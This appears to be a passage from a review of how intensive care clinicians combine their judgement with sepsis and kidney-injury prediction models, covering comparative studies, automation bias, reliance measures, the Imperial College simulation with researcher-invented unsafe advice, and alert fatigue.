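In the largest of the later studies, the doctors did better than the model. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) covers 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients in an American emergency department. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, one of 59 senior emergency physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. Their AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model limited to the data available by then and 0.67 for SOFA. Few blood results are back after 15 minutes, but a doctor can already see the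 patient and ask what happened. The physicians' lead may be somewhat overstated, because the study identified sepsis from the hospital's discharge diagnosis, which the first doctor's impression may have influenced.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, asked three ICU clinicians to predict death from the records of 72 past emergency patients with conditions such as sepsis, acute kidney injury and brain haemorrhage. They compared the clinicians with Decision2Care, a software agent that chooses which records to read and then gives a probability of death. The agent read about half of the records, while the clinicians could see them all.

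| AUROC, adjusted for how the cases were chosen | Agent | Range of the three clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.84 | 0.82–0.89 |

Bao and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the agent had got wrong, so we can see whether the clinicians would have caught its errors. The agent's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 cases, and at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of these. If each clinician had been wrong in a quarter of cases, independently of the agent and each other, at least two would have been wrong in only about 5 of the 33. Some patients probably died or survived against all the evidence in their records. Most of the clinicians were right in the other 13 cases, so combining the predictions might have helped, but the study did not test this.

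In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians with and without a model. Four clinicians with ICU experience read 20 cases from an American database and predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, kidney dysfunction, need for a vasopressor and need for a ventilator. They then saw the model's probabilities and could change their answers. The study compared each clinician's accuracy with the model's on each outcome, giving 16 comparisons.

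| | Better than the model | About equal | Worse than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Clinicians with the model | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The clinicians' Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rose by 12% on average. In six of the comparisons, the clinician with the model did better than the model alone, which would suggest that the two complement each other. But about 15% of the samples in the full dataset came from patients who died in hospital, so a random set of 20 would include about three deaths, and spotting one more of them would raise a clinician's sensitivity by about 33 percentage points. The clinicians also read the same cases twice, and a second look might have helped even without the model. Two of the outcomes were treatments, so a correct answer on those meant predicting what other doctors had decided.

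In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared ICU clinicians with models that predict circulatory and respiratory failure. They report notable gains for the models and think the models could complement clinicians' judgement, but describe the results as early.

Together, these studies do not show that either doctors or models are generally better. Doctors did best when they had examined the patient, and lost that advantage when researchers gave them only a record. An intensivist using a score at the bedside is in a situation more like that of the emergency physicians.

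### Measuring reliance

Researchers who record a clinician's answer before and after the advice, as López Alcaraz and colleagues did, can also measure how much the clinician relied on the advice. For yes-or-no answers, they need two rates. Suppose a doctor's first answer is wrong and the advice is right in 40 cases, and she switches in 24 of them. Her rate of switching to correct advice is 60%. If her first answer is right and the advice is wrong in another 20 cases, and she switches in 5, her rate of switching to incorrect advice is 25%.

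It helps when doctors follow correct advice much more often than incorrect advice. A doctor who always follows the advice has a rate of 100% for both kinds, and one who never follows it has a rate of 0% for both, so neither is judging the advice. A single overall rate (here 29 of 60) would hide the gap between the two rates.

For numbers such as doses and probabilities, researchers use the weight of advice:

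weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the woman with the falling blood pressure is on noradrenaline and her doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Software recommends 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.14. The weight is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.20 − 0.10), or 0.4, because the doctor moved 40% of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 would mean the doctor adopted it. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues moved about 18% closer to the AI, a weight of roughly 0.18.

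The weight does not show whether the doctor should have moved that far. If the best dose was 0.20, she relied on the software too little. If it was 0.12, she was 0.02 too low before the advice and 0.02 too high after it, so the size of her error did not change. In that case, a weight of 0.2 would have been ideal. Nobody knows the best dose in advance, and a change in her patient's blood pressure between the two decisions may have caused some of the increase.

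The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the doctor had planned 0.19 and ended up at 0.21, the weight would be 2, even though the change is trivial. The weight would be undefined if she had planned exactly the advised 0.20.

### When the pair does better

Whether a doctor and a model predict better together than either does alone depends on how often the doctor switches to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and then sees the model's. She switches in half of the cases where only the model is right and in a fifth of the cases where only she was right. The table applies these rates to two invented situations, one in which the doctor alone is more accurate than the model alone and one in which the model is more accurate.

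| | Doctor better alone | Model better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor's score alone | 80 | 70 |
| Model's score alone | 70 | 80 |
| Doctor's score with the model | 81 | 78 |

When the doctor is better alone, she gains 5 cases by switching to the model's answer and loses 4, so she gets 81 right, more than either would alone. When the model is better alone, she gains 10 and loses 2. Her net gain is then 8 cases instead of 1, but her total of 78 is still below the model's 80. To beat the model, she would have to switch in more than 60% of the cases that only the model gets right.

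Experiments have produced the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

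| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, therefore, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The benefit over people alone may be overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies reporting such a benefit were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

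In one of the experiments, participants used an AI with an accuracy of 73% to classify pictures of birds and to detect fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the same pattern can appear even if people judge the advice equally well in both situations. As the example of the invented doctor above shows, a tendency to keep their own first answer is enough to produce it.

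The averages combine experiments with very different results, so they are a poor guide to any particular task. They do give an intensivist reason to check whether the clinician or the model is more accurate alone before expecting a benefit from using both. Which is more accurate may differ between conditions, and between junior and senior doctors in the same unit.

The type of task also mattered. The combined effect was negative for decisions (−0.27) and positive for creative tasks, such as producing text or images (0.19), although the positive result could be due to chance. In an ICU example of a creative task, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated written explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of the ratings were 4 or higher when doctors had revised an AI's draft, compared with 65%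 for doctors' own texts and 53% for the AI's. A doctor can correct one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, but can't split up a decision to give antibiotics in this way.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance and gave the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to establish a benefit.

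*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn. Participants who never find out whether the advice was right have little chance of learning when to follow it. Intensivists get that feedback within days for AKI, but often not for suspected sepsis.

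### Reviews of medical studies

Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work with language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. The team calls the evidence preliminary.

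*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. But a study can report a benefit if clinicians improve on their own earlier performance, even if the AI alone would have done better. Most of the studies also measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

Several clinicians working with several models may do better than one of each. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which the most reliable diagnoses came from combining several people with several AI systems, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. The cases were written descriptions, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for real patients. An ICU round already brings several clinicians to each bed, but it spends only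 about four minutes on each patient, which would leave little time for them to give separate estimates before looking at the score.

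## How wrong advice gets accepted

An intensivist on a busy round often sees the risk score before making her own estimate. If the score is wrong, she has to notice the error and adjust her judgement. Hospitals generally count on her to do so, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

### Starting from the number

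An initial number pulls later estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a doctor would have put the risk of sepsis in the woman with the falling blood pressure at 20% from an examination alone, but first sees a mistaken score of 70%. After examining her, the doctor decides that 70% is too high and settles on 45%. The doctor feels that this corrects the score, but the estimate is still more than twice what it would have been without it.

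Doctors seem to defer more to an AI tool when they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study published in August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but they deferred to it more if they saw its answer first.

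A doctor can also read the evidence correctly and still act on a wrong risk score. In the simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The equivalent in intensive care would be a doctor who writes in the notes that infection is unlikely but gives antibiotics anyway because the score is 70%.

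### Ending the search

Suppose the woman's sepsis score is 55% and her doctor starts antibiotics and fluid. Sepsis would account for her results, so nobody arranges an ultrasound of her heart. If she has had a heart attack, the fluid may build up in her lungs while the artery stays blocked. The score may have been reasonable, but her doctor was wrong to treat it as a diagnosis, because it left a 45% chance of something else.

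*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument about aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. It also cites a medical example in which computer readings of electrocardiograms wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

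*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after opening information that showed it was wrong. A hospital's computer log may therefore show that a doctor viewed a troponin result, but not whether the doctor took it into account.

### Time pressure, fatigue and silence

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that high workload, complex tasks and lack of time all make automation bias more likely. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. The last two conditions are common in intensive care.

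A more accurate tool can lead doctors to accept more errors, because people check a reliable tool less. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a doctor who has learned to be wary of it catches 8 of the errors and accepts 2. A better tool is wrong in only 4 of 100 cases, but the doctor has mostly stopped checking it and so catches 1 error and accepts 3.

Doctors are unlikely to trust sepsis alerts that much, because most of them are false, but they may trust the absence of an alert. At the Michigan site in Wong and colleagues' study, about 98% of unflagged patients did not develop sepsis, so a doctor who assumes that an unflagged patient is safe will nearly always be right. If rechecking takes three minutes per patient, finding one missed case would take about two and a half hours. But the alert's sensitivity was 60%, so the unflagged group still included 40% of the patients who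 developed sepsis.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when machine advice labels a case as normal. The missing alert should reassure a doctor only a little, because its likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.83, or 0.48, which roughly halves the odds of sepsis. If the doctor initially puts the probability of sepsis at 30%, Bayes' rule lowers it to 17%, at which many doctors would still take blood cultures. The reduction is smaller if the doctor has already used much of the same evidence.

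This kind of error is also hard to find afterwards, because the record contains no alert to question. One proposed remedy for automation bias is selective prediction, in which software withholds a prediction when it is too uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this also increases false negatives. That would be a serious drawback in a sepsis tool, particularly if staff mistook a blank space on the screen for a low score.

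### Deference to apparent authority

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. This can be sensible, for example when a junior doctor on a first night in intensive care defers to a thoroughly tested model. It is a mistake when the doctor has only weak grounds for trusting the advice, such as a confident tone or a short run of correct answers.

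*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much influence a run of correct suggestions may have. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
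|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not have seen how much experience mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

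People may follow advice they say they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but accepted half of the incorrect ones. Asking staff how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on it.

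Clinicians' knowledge of how a tool was tested could also affect whether they accept its wrong advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The investigators had not told participants whether anyone had validated the system, and they think participants probably assumed it was free of errors.

### The Imperial College simulation

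The experiment most relevant to intensive care gave doctors more warning. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues told 38 ICU doctors that an AI tool had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Each doctor then saw six simulated patients with sepsis at Imperial College London, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

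After assessing a patient, the doctor chose an hourly rate of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline. A screen then showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

The researchers had invented all the advice. Each doctor received safe advice for four patients, including the first, and unsafe advice for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme dose, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

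Doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials, or 46%.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the advice | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in noradrenaline (micrograms/kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (17%) go ahead. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, which includes cases where the doctor did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion, because Festor and colleagues assume the senior doctor would most likely have rejected it. In about six cases, the doctor neither stopped the advice nor asked for help. Doctors might also let a machine give a dose they would not prescribe themselves, so the 17% is not the share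 who would have prescribed it.

The doctors were better at stopping unsafe advice than at letting safe advice through. A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the doctors responded at the same rates, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. They might not keep objecting this often for long, since nearly all their objections would be mistaken.

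Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. After unsafe advice, the average change in noradrenaline was 0.08, almost as much as the entire 0.10 dose the woman's doctor planned in the earlier example. The unsafe doses were so extreme that moving even a small part of the way towards one could change the dose substantially. The doctors who moved furthest tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have limited the harm in a real unit. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that doctors may improve weak advice as they adapt it, so partial adoption is not always harmful.

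### What predicted a miss

Festor and colleagues found no significant predictor of who would accept unsafe advice. Junior doctors (less than five years of ICU experience) stopped unsafe advice slightly less often than senior doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%), and if asking counts as catching the error, the two groups did about equally well. A unit with no senior doctor available at night would lose much of the protection that second opinions provide.

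Previous experience with AI made no detectable difference. The doctors who missed the most unsafe advice tended to start with doses further from the group's average, but this was not statistically significant either. There were only about 13 misses to analyse, so even a fairly strong predictor could have gone undetected.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. That is too few to estimate how common this is, but it shows that a colleague can make a machine's advice seem more authoritative. On a real unit, a colleague might equally talk a doctor out of a mistake.

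### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) was published earlier but reports on the same experiment. The two papers share an ethics approval number and the same six cases, and the 19 participants in the eye-tracking paper are those of the 38 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. Its results therefore describe half of the group in more detail and do not independently confirm the findings from the full group.

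The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704. Nearly all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, which covered

- how much better the software rated its advice than the alternatives,
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality,
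- the five most influential inputs, and
- the three most influential past cases.

The doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. This could mean they did not investigate why the advice differed from their own plan. But they had just assessed the patient, and an extreme dose may need no investigation.

The results on explanations are weaker than they first appear. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few participants to tell whether such a difference was real. Only 6 of the 19 doctors were senior, a smaller share than in the full group. Each patient's explanations were also the same for safe and unsafe advice, so reading them more carefully might not have exposed the error.

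After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations fairly useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Developers who ask clinicians whether explanations are useful may therefore learn little about whether the clinicians use them.

### An earlier test of explanations

The best-known evidence on explanations is an older trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at American hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. According to The Hospitalist, the trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023. The participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.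 About half saw image-based explanations with an AI model's predictions.

The clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without a model. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not prevent the drop.

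If accuracy changed by the same amounts in practice, a hospital that used the standard model with explanations for 72% of its patients and the biased model for the other 28% would see roughly no net change in accuracy. So a tool that is usually right can fail to improve accuracy overall if it is consistently wrong for a particular group of patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour suggested that explanations may fail to expose a bad model because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. An image that highlights part of the lung, for example, shows where a model found its evidence but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly. The trial ended just as chatbots were becoming widely available, so as a measure of clinicians' habits it is now mainly of historical interest.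 It is still a clear reason not to assume that an explanation will reveal a model's faults.

### Does training help?

Festor and colleagues recommend teaching clinical teams what a tool is for and where it fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 trial in NEJM AI, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

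The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors in half of their cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss in the cases with errors may have been about twice as large, since the second group's average also includes the cases without errors.

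The trial shows that physicians can still follow bad advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. In electronic prescribing, neither training about automation bias nor prompts to check the advice had much success, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

Warnings about individual cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval, from 1.4 to 13.9, includes effects too small to matter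 much. The trial tested the benchmark result and the traffic light together, so it does not show whether the traffic light alone would have helped.

Reading a risk score differs from consulting a chatbot, which names a diagnosis and gives reasons that a physician can check against the case. A sepsis score of 55% contains no statement to check. But a chatbot's fluent reasons may also persuade physicians in a way that a bare number cannot.

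The marking scheme may also have made the effect larger than it would be for a risk score. Physicians earned points for possible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for next steps, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). They could copy all of these from the chatbot's text, including its errors, but an intensivist cannot copy a treatment plan from a risk score. The physicians also chose whether to consult ChatGPT, whereas a sepsis alert may appear unrequested.

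### What simulations leave out

The Imperial doctors had no time limit, and those in the eye-tracking group took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. That is only about a minute longer than German intensivists spend on each patient during morning rounds, but the Imperial doctors had no other patients or phone calls to deal with. They also knew they were in a study of AI advice. Both conditions probably made them more careful than they would be during a night shift.

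The errors were also unusually easy to spot. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors would follow dangerous advice. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to notice, and a risk score of 55% that should have been 20% might be harder still, because both numbers are plausible. Even with extreme doses, doctors did not fully agree on which were safe. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the ratings matched their own.

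Other features of the simulation could make the results look worse than they would be in real care. Intensivists usually set a target blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the noradrenaline. If the dose were far too high, the nurse would see the pressure climb and could lower the dose. The simulation allowed only one decision per patient, so nobody could see the effects of a mistake and correct it. On a real shift, doctors might therefore accept wrong advice more often but do less harm each time.

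A session of about an hour also cannot show how doctors behave after months with the same tool, when they may know its weaknesses better or have lost some skill in working without it. Researchers could follow doctors on real shifts, but they could not ethically give them unsafe advice about real patients, so they would have to wait for the software to make mistakes.

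## Why clinicians ignore correct warnings

In the Imperial College simulation, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations along with most of the unsafe ones. Staff on real wards also close many alerts without acting on them, which researchers call overriding. Whether an override counts as under-reliance depends largely on why the clinician closed the alert.

| Reason for closing the alert | Example | Is it under-reliance? |
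|---|---|---|
| The doctor already knows | She has been on antibiotics for an hour | No |
| The alert is probably false | Most sepsis alerts on the unit are | Only if checking would have been worth the time |
| No action follows from it | The alert is for kidney injury, and she is already off every drug that could harm her kidneys | No, unless the doctor has overlooked a useful step |
| The doctor distrusts the model | An earlier version raised many useless alerts | Yes, if the alert is right and the model is better than the doctor believes |

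Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so they often know about a problem before an alert appears. In a children's ICU described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, sepsis alerts appeared more than twice as often as was desirable, and often after bedside clinicians had identified severe sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts.

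A false sepsis alert can still flag a patient who is getting seriously ill. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) examined the false alarms of COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed in San Diego. About half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as needing a vasopressor or a ventilator. A doctor who closes such an alert because she doubts the patient has an infection may be right about sepsis but miss that the patient is getting worse.

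Staff value a prediction more when it comes with a specific intervention, according to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*. Alerts for acute kidney injury give staff less to act on, but they do change some decisions. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. An intensivist who has already taken these steps gains little from the alert.

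Clinicians may be right to distrust one model but wrong to extend that distrust to the next. In Michigan, at least, version 1 of the Epic model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis. A doctor who learned to ignore version 1 there and now ignores version 2 as well is probably relying too little on version 2.

### One shift, forty alerts

In an invented example, a sepsis model in a 20-bed ICU raises 40 alerts during a 12-hour shift. Two are correct, so the positive predictive value is 5%. One doctor checks all the alerts, spending four minutes on each.

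| | Alerts | True | True and new to the doctor | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert, nobody suspects sepsis | 12 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| First alert, treatment already under way | 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat alert, no new data | 24 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Total | 40 | 2 | 1 | 160 |

Checking every alert takes the doctor 160 minutes, or 22% of the shift, and finds two true cases, one of which she already suspected. If she checks only the alerts in the top row, she finds the unsuspected case in 48 minutes. She can therefore ignore 70% of the alerts without under-relying on them.

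In general, a check is worthwhile if

p × B > c,

where p is the probability that the alert is both true and new to the doctor, c is the time the check takes, and B is the most time she would take from other patients to find one such case. For the top row p is 1/12, so B has to exceed only 48 minutes. If a repeat alert had a 1 in 500 chance of revealing something new, B would have to exceed 33 hours.

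Suppose that late in the shift, the doctor has checked nine alerts from the top row, found nothing, and closes the tenth unread. The tenth alert is true, and is for a 58-year-old man whose breathing rate has slowly risen. The nine false alarms made it seem less believable, but they are a poor reason to skip it. If each alert has a 1 in 12 chance of being true, nine in a row will be false 46% of the time.

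Skipping the alert saves her four minutes, but the man gets antibiotics six hours later, when his blood pressure drops. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a roughly 4 to 8% rise in mortality. If that rise is relative and compounds every hour, a 20% risk of death becomes 25 to 32% over six hours. Skipping all alerts like those in the top row would then lead to about one extra death for every 100 to 230 alerts and save 7 to 15 hours of a doctor's time. This assumes that the delay itself causes the extra deaths, which an association cannot prove.

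A six-hour delay in giving antibiotics is realistic. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where nurses received its alerts. Their analysis predicted that an 80-year-old man with sepsis would get antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected", and 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse had promised to tell a doctor immediately. Some of the gap probably arose because infections were harder to recognise in the patients whose nurses suspected none.

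### How often staff respond

Nurses in Boussina and colleagues' study received an average of only 1.65 alerts each per month. They closed 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and in more than half of cases they answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, another sepsis system, raised 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians eventually entered an evaluation for 89% of them, but for only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A busy doctor may treat the patient first and enter the evaluation afterwards, so a late entry does not always mean late treatment.

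Response looks much lower in a trial of AKI alerts at six American hospitals, where about a third of the 6,030 patients were in intensive care. Attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge, saw a median of 35% of the alerts (Ai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*). The alert appeared to anyone authorised to write orders who opened the patient's chart, so this figure partly reflects how often junior doctors and other staff opened the chart instead. It does not mean that attending physicians ignored the other 65%.

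These studies measured whether clinicians saw, answered or agreed with an alert. To measure under-reliance, researchers would also need to know how many of the ignored alerts were correct and contained information the clinician didn't already have.

### Do false alerts lower later response?

Staff who receive too many alerts respond to fewer of them, which is usually called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test whether overload or desensitisation explains it. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they receive many at once or many uninformative ones. If desensitisation is the cause, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often as they get used to it.

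The results favoured overload as the explanation. Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, low acceptance may also increase the share of repeats, because a reminder that a clinician declines can come back at the next visit. Reminders about vaccines and cancer screening are also much less urgent than sepsis alerts.

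Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results. In one study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An influential review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts on hospital wards, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. The COMPOSER nurses responded consistently over five months, but they received fewer than two alerts a month, so they had little reason to tire of them.

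One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no alert fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A hospital should therefore check whether staff use the alerts before taking a lack of complaints as approval.

### Ignore, negotiate, consider or trust

Override rates show only whether clinicians accepted or rejected each warning. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied the reasoning behind such decisions by asking 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud while deciding on screen how to treat four past patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor based on how past patients fared. The researchers chose moments when the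 advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Advice had no effect | Clinician switched fully to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

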